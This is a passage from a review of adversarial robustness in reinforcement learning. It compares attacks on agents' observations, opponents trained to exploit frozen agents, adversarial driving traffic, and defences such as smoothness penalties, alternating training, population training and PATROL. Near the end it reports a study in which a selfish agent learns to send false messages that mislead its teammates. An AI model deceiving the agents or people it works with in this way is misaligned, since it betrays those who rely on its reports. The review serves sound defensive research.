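Exact solutions are out of reach for large problems, so people train defences that work reasonably well. The obvious method is to train the agent under a gradient attack like that of 2017. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that this mostly failed. A simulated humanoid trained with attacks on half its steps scored 234 without an attack, compared with 5,271 for a naive one. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the same method cut the score without an attack from 21 to about 10, and an attacker could still hold the agent to −21.

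Their own defence trains no adversary. It starts from a bound on what any allowed falsification can cost:

$$\max_s\big[V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big]\;\le\; C\,\max_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big).$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the policy's value without an attack, and $\tilde V_\pi$ is its value under the strongest attack. The distance $D_{TV}$ between two sets of action probabilities ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If small changes in the observation barely change the agent's actions, no attack can do much damage.

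The constant is $C=2\,[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]\,R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a single step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but no attack could reduce the agent's discounted return by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore uninformative unless $D_{TV}$ is below about 1%. It is more useful as a reason to make the agent's actions smooth than as a guarantee.

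For a robot whose policy chooses an average action $\mu(s)$ and varies around it with spread $\sigma_i$ in each joint $i$, the smoothness penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\sum_i\frac{\big(\mu_i(\hat{s})-\mu_i(s)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual objective. For agents with a few discrete actions, the penalty instead trains them to keep ranking their preferred action first throughout $B(s)$.

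The worst $\hat{s}$ is hard to find. At the true observation, the difference and its gradient are both zero, so a plain gradient search that starts there never moves. One solution is to add random noise to the search. Another is to compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs over $B(s)$. This bound also covers falsifications that a search would miss, and can certify that some actions will not change under any allowed attack.

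The penalty worked much better than the naive method. In Pong, the agent kept its perfect score of 21 under attack. The humanoid trained with the penalty scored 6,074 under the strongest of five attacks, compared with 884 for the naive one, and it also did better without an attack.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a limit of smoothness penalties with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog it makes sense to take the wide one. A smoothness penalty can steady the agent's steps on the narrow bridge, but it gives the agent no reason to choose the wide one, because the penalty applies to each observation separately.

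Zhang and colleagues introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, as in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, with the same risk that they keep cycling through the same strategies. The agent learns from the reward it collects under attack, so it has a reason to avoid routes that the adversary can easily sabotage. ATLA can also give the agent a memory by using a recurrent network.

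The 2021 paper compared both defences on four simulated robots. Each cell below gives the clean score and then the lowest score under six kinds of attack, including the learned one:

| Training | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Naive, with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
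| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Robustness varied a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness.

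Memory alone does little for a naive agent, but on every robot it helps an agent that trains with an adversary. The penalty does much better than ATLA on the ant. The ant's observation contains 111 numbers, compared with 11 for the hopper, which may make it harder for the adversary to learn a useful attack in training. On the half-cheetah, the penalised agent loses only about a sixth of its score under attack, but its clean score is half that of the naive agent. Increasing the weight of the smoothness penalty doesn't solve this. At the largest weight Zhang and colleagues tried on the hopper, the agent's clean score fell to 1,436.

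The combination is the most robust on all four robots. Its clean score is slightly above the naive agent's on the hopper and 6 to 14% below it on the others, which seems a reasonable loss for an agent that expects attacks. Nakanishi and colleagues estimate that alternation also takes about twice the usual experience. They avoid this by using the agent's own value estimates in place of a separately trained adversary, which works because a situation's value to the adversary is exactly the negative of its value to the agent.

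### A better attacker

The scores in that table held for about five months, until *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-part attack called PA-AD. A "director" learns which action to push the agent toward, and an "actor" searches the allowed false observations for the one that brings the agent closest to that action. The director has far less to learn than an adversary that must produce the whole false observation, because a game has only a handful of joystick moves but thousands of pixels. The actor needs access to the agent's network, which a tester has but an outside attacker may not.

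In the Atari game RoadRunner, how robust a naive agent appeared depended heavily on the attacker. The agent scored 46,278 without an attack and 43,615 against the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which had failed to learn a good attack on images. PA-AD, with the same number of training steps and the same limit on pixel changes (0.0005), reduced the score to 0.

Sun and colleagues then attacked the defended robots. These are the scores under PA-AD, with the same limits on falsification as before:

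| Training | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| ATLA, with memory and penalty | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| Alternating training against PA-AD | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

The best-defended ant's score fell from 3,765 to 220. It still did far better than the naive ant, so the training had helped, but most of its apparent robustness had depended on the attackers being weak.

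The last row shows agents that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD. These agents recovered much of the loss, and their clean scores were slightly higher than those of the ATLA agents. But this row makes them look more robust than they are, because the test used the kind of attack they had trained against. Against the older learned adversary, the new hopper scored 1,529, below the ATLA hopper's 1,772.

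### Hundreds of attackers

A learned attacker can fail just because its learning rate or other training settings were badly chosen. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of PA-AD that differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of settings, about 22 per defence, overlapped little between defences. Settings that broke one defence often did little to another, so a tester can't tune an attacker on one agent and reuse it on the rest.

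They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Besides PA-AD, these included the learned adversary from 2021 and Robust Sarsa, an attack from 2020 that learns how valuable each action is to the agent and steers it towards bad ones. The table gives clean scores followed by the lowest score under any attack:

| Defence | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
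|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating training against PA-AD | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

RADIAL trains on a computed upper bound on the agent's loss under attack. WocaR-RL trains an extra network to estimate the worst case. Neither WocaR-RL nor the two alternating methods included a smoothness penalty in this comparison.

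On the walker, five of the six defences kept less than a third of their clean score. The agents trained against PA-AD held up fairly well against it, scoring 3,737, but they scored only 1,624 against Robust Sarsa, an older and simpler attack.

Andam and colleagues also rewrote the defences, used a newer simulator and gave the agents no memory, so better attackers don't explain every difference from the 2021 results. The smoothness penalty did better on the half-cheetah than it had in 2021, and far worse on the walker.

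Testers who try too few attackers can miss a serious flaw in an agent. Suppose 1% of settings produce an attacker that finds the flaw, and a tester picks settings at random. The tester misses the flaw 74% of the time with 30 attackers, about 13% of the time with 200, and practically never with more than 2,000. An agent's lowest score can only fall as testers try more attackers, so the published score is an upper limit on its worst-case performance. The true figure could be much lower if testers tried few settings or tuned the attackers on a different agent.

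Averages also hide the problem. In an example from Andam and colleagues, the agent with the best average of five against 432 attackers still failed catastrophically against some of them. They prefer to report the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers.

Advis, their own defence, needs no adversary and no extra experience. It first computes how far a falsified observation could shift the agent's actions, as the smoothness penalty can. It then goes back over the episodes that the agent has already played and asks how likely each action would have been under a worst-case falsification, which makes good actions rarer and bad ones more common. For a whole episode, the weight is the product

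$$\rho=\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that played the episode and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is its worst-case version. Averaging the episodes' rewards with these weights estimates what the agent would earn under attack, and training pushes that estimate up. Such products can explode or shrink to nothing over long episodes, so the method works on short stretches and raises $\epsilon$ gradually.

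With similar batch sizes, training Advis took a little over a third as long as alternating training against PA-AD. Advis has the best worst-case score on all three robots, but its clean score on the hopper is the lowest, about a fifth below the average of the other methods. On the walker, its advantage disappears when the comparison covers more than about the most damaging 2% of attackers, and the plain smoothness penalty does better. Advis is therefore probably the better choice for the walker only if the user expects a determined attacker.

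### Changes that no attacker designed

All of these tests keep the false observation inside $B(s)$, but a smudged lens or a brighter screen can take the observation outside it without any attacker. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on such simple visual changes: brightness, contrast, blur, compression artefacts, slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two and a small change of perspective.

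Naive agents were fragile. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees in the game BankHeist cut a naive agent's score by 99.7%. Surprisingly, defended agents were often worse. Korkmaz varied the strength of several changes and found wide ranges in which the defended agents lost more than the naive ones. Over one range of brightness, the defended agent's score collapsed completely while the naive agent's barely changed.

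The defended agents used the smoothness penalty or RADIAL. Korkmaz calls both adversarial training, because they compute worst-case falsifications during training, but neither trains a separate adversary. The result may not apply to ATLA, which the experiment did not include.

There were exceptions. At one set of strengths, blurring cut the naive BankHeist agent's score by 98% and the smoothness-penalised agent's by 0.3%. Most other changes at those strengths ruined every agent's score, so they reveal little about which kind of agent is more robust. The evidence supports the conclusion that a defence against tiny, precisely chosen pixel changes can make an agent more sensitive to some large, untargeted ones, but not the broader claim that naive training is more robust.

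Korkmaz's explanation is based on spatial frequency, meaning how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Worst-case falsifications mostly add fine detail, while changes in brightness and perspective affect broad shapes. An agent trained to withstand worst-case falsifications may come to rely more on features that changes in brightness and perspective disturb. This is plausible and fits the brightness result, but the frequency measurements cover only the pictures, not what the agents learned from them.

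### Adjusting the attack to the situation

Agents also specialise when only the strength of the attack changes. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* took a half-cheetah that could already run and trained it further under attacks of one constant strength. Each agent did well at the strength it had trained against and much worse at significantly higher or lower strengths. Training with random strengths gave broader protection.

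Neither scheme accounts for where the agent is. An agent can lose most of its sight for a moment on open ground and recover, but the same attack on a narrow bridge makes the task impossible. If the bridge is the only way across, constant strong attacks there may teach the agent not to try crossing.

A reward-preserving attack adapts to this by leaving a set fraction $\alpha$ of the reward at stake within reach. For every situation $s$ and action $a$, an agent that plays as well as possible under the attack must still be able to earn

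$$Q^{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[Q^{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q^{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose the agent could earn 100 with no attack and 20 under the strongest one. With $\alpha=0.6$, the agent must still be able to earn at least 68 under the attack. On open ground, an attack at nearly full strength may meet this requirement, while on the bridge only a mild one will.

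Nobody can compute these values exactly for a robot, so the method learns them. A network estimates how much reward a slightly older copy of the agent would get if it were attacked now with a change of a given size. At each step, the program tries 40 sizes, from the maximum downwards, and finds the largest that keeps the estimate above the limit. It then draws the actual size at random, mostly below that value, so that the network is also trained on other sizes. A standard gradient attack determines the direction of the change.

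Values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gave robust agents, and 0.6 was best. That agent earned more reward than the agents trained with random strengths, both without an attack and at every attack strength tested. Adapting the attack therefore improved the defence and reduced how much reward training sacrificed when there was no attack. The result comes from a single simulated robot, with three training runs per setting, and the main comparison used the same gradient attack in training and testing. After the walker's collapse under Robust Sarsa, it would be worth testing these agents against a few hundred learned attackers before relying on them.

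## Opponents trained to beat one fixed agent, from 2019

Few attackers can edit what an agent's sensors report. A hostile driver can't add noise to another car's camera image, but he can affect what the camera records by choosing where to drive. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an opponent could confuse a well-trained agent solely through its own actions in their shared environment.

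Gleave and colleagues' attacker controls the other player in a two-player game. It can play against the victim as often as it likes and observe the victim's actions, but it can't inspect the victim's network. The victim's policy stays frozen, so the attacker again faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic because engineers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for an opponent that learns to exploit one victim in this way.

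### Winning from the floor

The victims were simulated robots from earlier work at OpenAI, and they played four games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two humanoids, and Sumo Ants is a wrestling match between two four-legged robots. Each robot senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

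The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a positive reward for winning, a negative reward for losing or drawing, and no other guidance on how to win.

In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary in the penalty shootout didn't stand up either.

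In the wrestling game Sumo Humans, a player who lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary beat two other victims less often than normal opponents did.

In most of these games, strange behaviour beat the victims only if the opponent had learned it by training against them. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, although they won 30 to 50% of penalty shootouts.

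### Blindfolding the victim

To check that the adversary was winning by affecting what the runner saw, Gleave and colleagues built a "masked" runner, which used the same network but always received a typical starting position in place of the opponent's real one. The masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. It did worse than the unmasked runner against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, because it couldn't see the blocker.

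These robots did worse when they received more information, which would never happen to an ideal reasoner, because it could ignore the extra information. The number of joints that the adversary could move also seemed to matter. The attack worked much less well in Sumo Ants, where 15 numbers describe the opponent's joints, than in Sumo Humans, where 24 do. But the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways, most obviously in how easily they fall over.

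Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. They fitted a statistical model to the activity that a normal opponent produced, then used it to measure how probable the activity was under other opponents. The activity the adversary produced was the least probable, slightly less probable than the activity produced by an opponent moving at random. It also varied more from one moment to the next. This fits the idea that the adversary pushes the network into conditions where training never shaped its behaviour.

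### Fine-tuning and its failure

The obvious defence is to let the victim practise against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of this with the runner. In the first, the runner practised only against the adversary and forgot how to play against a normal blocker. In the second, it met the adversary in half of its episodes and a normal blocker in the other half. Practice lasted 20 million steps, as long as the adversary's own training (Gleave, 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*).

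| Runner | Losses to normal blocker | Losses to first adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned on both opponents | 57% | about 10% |

In normal play, the runner went from winning slightly more than half its games to slightly fewer than half, though Gleave describes the drop as small.

Gleave and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had won against the original runner, but they did it by lying where the runner would trip over them. Fine-tuning appears to have removed one way of confusing the runner but left it just as easy to beat by other means. The new adversaries also beat the original runner.

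Training on a stronger adversary helps somewhat. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, point out that many games are not zero-sum, so an adversary that only collects its own reward may do little harm to the victim. Their adversary maximises the difference

$$V^{\text{adversary}}(s)-V^{\text{victim}}(s),$$

where each $V$ is the reward that a player can expect from state $s$ onwards. In the strategy game StarCraft II, it won 98% of games, against 31% for the 2019 method. In Sumo Ants, it found a loophole in the rules. A robot that leaves the ring without touching its opponent gets a draw, so the adversary jumped out.

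Guo and colleagues retrained victims against either an older or a stronger kind of adversary, then tested them against both. In StarCraft II, the victim trained against the stronger adversary won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the older one. The victim trained against the older adversary won or drew 87% of games against it but only 4% against the stronger one. The gap against the stronger adversary was much smaller in You Shall Not Pass, at 93% versus 86%. Retraining barely hurt normal play in any of the games, and it greatly improved normal play in StarCraft II. However, Guo and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the retrained victims.

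Retraining sometimes doesn't stop even the adversary it targets. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained a team of victims against three fixed adversaries. The victims still won only 44% of the time when attacked, compared with 82% when not attacked.

### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play is a form of adversarial training in which the opponent improves along with the agent. If each player always learned a best response, self-play would converge to an unexploitable equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues' results show that these robots had not reached one.

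One reason is that the runner trains against a narrow range of opponents. Older versions of a trained blocker mostly try to block, so a runner can train for hundreds of millions of steps without facing one that curls up on the floor. The adversary starts from random parameters, so it has no blocking behavior to unlearn.

As Littman warned, the players can also get stuck in a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change to its policy, although a large change would help. Neural networks usually learn by small changes, so more self-play adds little.

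A third problem is that self-play measures an agent's progress by whether it beats its earlier versions. This works if agents can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. The results in You Shall Not Pass look more like rock, paper, scissors. The adversary beats the original runner but loses to the masked one, which does worse than the original against a normal blocker. An agent can therefore keep improving against its past versions without getting any closer to being safe against other opponents.

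Gleave suggested applying the fine-tuning defence repeatedly. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried ten rounds of this in four games, and the policies never settled. Even in a simple coin-matching game, repeated retraining falls into the same cycle as Vinitsky and colleagues' robot in the wind.

### Population training

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that fine-tuning had failed because the victim faced too few kinds of adversary. Much like Vinitsky and colleagues, they trained an agent against a population of $n$ opponents. These opponents were full players in the game, and each trained as much as the agent did, so the total training was $n+1$ times the agent's own.

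They also used a stricter test than Vinitsky and colleagues' swaps. After 25 million steps, they froze each agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million. Most comparisons used five agents, with three adversaries attacking each.

Their first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating an agent trained by self-play, though the agents varied widely and some resisted the attack. Czempin and Gleave then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Larger populations generally made the adversaries take longer, but with diminishing returns. At 80, the adversaries needed almost twice as long as they did against agents trained by self-play.

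The gain is small for the amount of training required. Training one agent with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps, 81 times the agent's own 25 million, and doesn't quite double the attacker's work. The agents still lost on average to adversaries that kept training. Oddly, adversaries attacking the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so with long enough training the self-play agents came out ahead. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to unstable adversary training, which would make it more a flaw in the test than a strength of self-play.

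The second game, Simple Push, gave a better result. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and tries to stay close to it, while the other has to work out the target from the first player's movements. The attack failed even against self-play agents until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other signals from a set of 50. These signals had no effect on the game, and a perfect player would ignore them. An agent trained with two opponents did about as well under attack as a self-play agent did against its usual partner, and adding more opponents didn't improve the result.

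Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents an agent needs to train against may depend on how many broad strategies the game allows. Simple Push has only a handful, which would explain why two opponents were enough. If they are right, a few opponents could also be enough in a game with complicated graphics but few sensible strategies, though two small games are too little evidence to settle this.

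They argue that the drawback is often tolerable, because a defender can limit how many games an outsider plays against the agent. This protection depends on what the attacker can access, though. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries in a simulated football game that could read the activity of the victim's network while they played. After 5 million steps, these adversaries did as well as ordinary ones after 50 million. If the agent's parameters leak, an attacker may therefore need far fewer games. Casper and colleagues think this favors defenders, since developers always have this access to their own agents and most attackers don't.

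More elaborate population methods have the same limits. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) froze agents for the fighting game Street Fighter and trained a new opponent against each. Agents from two population methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained only in single-player mode, but no method reliably produced an agent that was hard to exploit. According to *DiffFP* (2025), self-play is still the dominant approach because it scales well and has worked in many domains.

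### Searching for an equilibrium

PATROL, the method that Guo and colleagues published in 2023, aims directly for an equilibrium. Let $V(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected reward when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. In a zero-sum game, the pair $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for all other policies,

$$V(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)\;\le\;V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2).$$

The right-hand half is the guarantee that PATROL is after, since no attacker's policy $\pi_2$ can push player 1 below $V(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$.

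The training procedure resembles self-play with a small pool of candidates on each side:

1. Start with $K$ policies for each player.
2. For each policy, find the opponent in the other player's pool that does the most damage to it.
3. Train the policy against that opponent for a while, with the opponent frozen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for both players, then play every policy against every opponent and keep the strongest on each side.

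Guo and colleagues prove that this converges to an approximate equilibrium, under several assumptions. The game must be zero-sum, with two players who move at the same time. Rewards must be bounded, the value function must be smooth, and the learning rate must stay within certain limits. The network that estimates values must be large enough and be trained on enough episodes. The number of episodes needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many.

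Near its end, the proof makes its most demanding assumption, that $K$ is large enough for the pool to contain the strongest possible opponent. But self-play went wrong because agents did not meet the strongest opponent in training, and the main experiments used $K=2$. The proof is therefore better evidence for the idea than for any particular trained agent.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure a high win rate, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In You Shall Not Pass, the PATROL agent in one of the two roles won only 24% of games against the PATROL agent in the other. If that pair is an equilibrium, 24% is the most that any agent can guarantee in that role. The proof does not cover turn-based games such as Go, where researchers had already attacked superhuman programs.

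In seven toy games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while the versions of self-play often failed to converge. Guo and colleagues then trained agents for the four robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, and attacked them with new adversaries. The adversaries won less often against PATROL agents than against self-play agents, though the difference was unclear in Sumo Ants, where such attacks rarely work. The adversaries also no longer behaved strangely, which suggests that they had no easy way left to confuse the agents.

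No new adversary did better on average against a PATROL agent than the agent's own training partner did. Guo and colleagues think this confirms the lower bound. It also shows that the attacks failed to find the most damaging opponent already known, the training partner, so a better attacker would probably do more harm.

Unlike fine-tuning, PATROL didn't weaken normal play. For example, the original OpenAI runner and blocker both won fewer games against PATROL agents than against new self-play agents. Training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play (41.5 hours instead of 24 for You Shall Not Pass), which is far less computation than a population of 80 requires. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) takes another approach to a provable defence, training the agent and the adversary together but at very different learning speeds. It reports stable training and less exploitable agents in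 a robot sumo game.

### Drivers and unfamiliar attackers

An equilibrium against every possible opponent is not much use to a self-driving car, because another driver can always cause a crash by ramming it. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces ADV-0, which limits the attacker to plausible traffic. The attacker chooses the path $Y$ of another vehicle, given the road and traffic $X$. Its ideal strategy is

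$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y\mid X)\;\propto\;P_{\text{traffic}}(Y\mid X)\,\exp\!\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big).$$

Here $P_{\text{traffic}}$ is how likely real traffic is to take that path, and $J(\pi,Y)$ is the reward the driving agent $\pi$ would earn if traffic took it. Paths that lower the agent's reward become more likely, but very unnatural ones stay rare. Because $J$ covers the agent's whole reward, the attacker can also learn to make the agent stall at a junction or leave the road, whereas earlier attackers mostly aimed for collisions.

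The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the attacker favors harmful paths. Near zero, the attacker always picks the most harmful path it can find, which made training worse, probably because the attacks were too hard for the driver early on. At 5, it hardly attacked. The best value was 0.1.

The attacker and the driver take turns learning. The program generates several possible paths for the attacker in the same scene and estimates the driver's reward for each by comparing it with paths that the driver took recently. The attacker then learns to favour the more harmful of each pair of paths, and the driver practises against the updated attacker.

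The test used a simulator with scenes from real driving logs. The table shows the percentage of test runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT, SAGE and a simple heuristic are other ways of generating dangerous traffic, and ADV-0 drivers had not trained on any of them.

| Driver's training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks |
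|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 |
| CAT attacks | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ADV-0, attacker doesn't learn | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 |

Against the three unfamiliar attackers, ADV-0 drivers crashed about 25% of the time, compared with 34% for drivers trained only on recorded traffic. They even handled CAT's attacks better than drivers that had trained against those attacks. More than half of the nine-point improvement also appears in recorded traffic with no attacker, so much of it may come from better driving in general. That is still a good result, since the other defences with learned opponents often made normal performance worse.

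These unfamiliar attackers are a milder test than a newly trained adversary, because they use fixed methods of attack and were not trained for millions of steps against the finished driver. The driver also crashes in 16% of ordinary recorded scenes, so it is far from ready for real roads.

The method comes with a lower bound on performance in real traffic. It takes the driver's reward under attack and subtracts

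$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}]},$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from ordinary traffic and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of the root is about 140 times $V_{\max}$. The bound therefore says almost nothing unless $D_{KL}$ is tiny, on the order of one ten-thousandth. The tests on dangerous scenes from real logs are more informative. With traffic that reacted to the driver, ADV-0 drivers had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% after training on CAT and 90% after training on recorded traffic.

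### More varied ordinary partners

An agent may also gain resistance without meeting an adversary. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained five simulated robots to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walked on the other side of a road that neither robot nor human could cross. The human had no effect on the task, and each robot knew the exact position of everything, so it had both a reason to ignore the human and the information it needed to do so.

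In training, the human took a random action at every step, and the robots learned to score close to the maximum of 6. Lim and Soh then trained human adversaries against them. Some learned to loiter near a corner of the map, at which point the robot froze on its way to the second box until time ran out. Adversaries could also disable robots they had not trained against. One robot's average score fell by 6.05, to below zero, against a human that had trained on a different robot.

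A human that takes a new random action at every step rarely gets far from where it started, so the robots had seen it in only part of its area. Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that picked a random direction and kept to it for 5 to 15 steps. This human was no more hostile than the first, but it covered much more of the area. The new robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 against all fifteen adversaries, practically the same as against a harmless human.

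The robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots hadn't simply learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh suspect that the robots had seen enough positions to respond sensibly to all of them, but did not test this. They also warn that such broad coverage may be impossible in more complex settings, and that nobody knows in general how to design suitable training partners. Their experiments used one learning algorithm and one small map. They don't say whether they trained new adversaries against the new robots or reused the old ones. Given what happened to the fine-tuned runner, this considerably affects how strong the evidence is.

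## Teams with a hidden traitor, from 2020

An agent in a two-player contest knows which player is its opponent, but an agent in a team may not, because a member that secretly works against the team looks like all the others. Much of the literature calls such a traitor a Byzantine agent. It could be a robot that an attacker has taken over.

Cooperation makes naive agents exploitable because they learn to rely on each other. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from StarCraft II, where soldiers win fights by all shooting the weakest enemy first. This works only if the soldiers agree on which enemy is weakest. The attack slightly alters what each soldier sees so that they disagree. It needs no access to the soldiers' networks, and as few as 1,000 recorded steps of their observations can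 be enough to prepare it.

Self-play doesn't fix this. Opponents in a zero-sum game attack each other's weaknesses, but teammates share a reward, so they learn to avoid each other's weaknesses, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. A loyal team can therefore train for a long time without anyone testing those weaknesses.

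### One selfish member

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much one member can gain from its teammates' trust. Their agents move around a grid and learn what messages, in the form of lists of numbers, to send to teammates within range. In two of the three tasks, six agents explore a map, and each earns a reward for entering a cell that nobody has visited. One of these tasks counts only the cells in the right-hand half. In the third task, sixteen agents have to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

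Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained a loyal team. They then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed frozen. The table shows average returns per agent, with the selfish member either silent or able to send messages:

| Task | Loyal team | Teammates, selfish member silent | Teammates, selfish member talking | Selfish member, silent | Selfish member, talking |
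|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the map | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Explore half the map | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Reach a goal | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

The selfish agent did worse than its teammates on every task when it could not communicate. Once it could, its return more than doubled and theirs fell sharply. To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to turn them back into observations. The loyal agents' messages were truthful, while the selfish agent sent false reports, for example about which cells it had already covered.

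This agent learned to lie because the agents were competing for a limited supply of reward, not because anyone had rewarded it for lying or for harming the team. In a version of the game without this competition, its messages made no difference.

The team recovered almost completely when it resumed training alongside the liar, scoring 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1 on the three tasks. The selfish member then earned 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, less than it had earned by staying silent. However, this test used a liar the team had trained with, and a new one might have found another lie that worked.

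Researchers have since tried to prepare teams for a traitor by attacking members during training, teaching each agent to judge who is loyal, or limiting how much any one message can affect a decision.

### Attacking members during training

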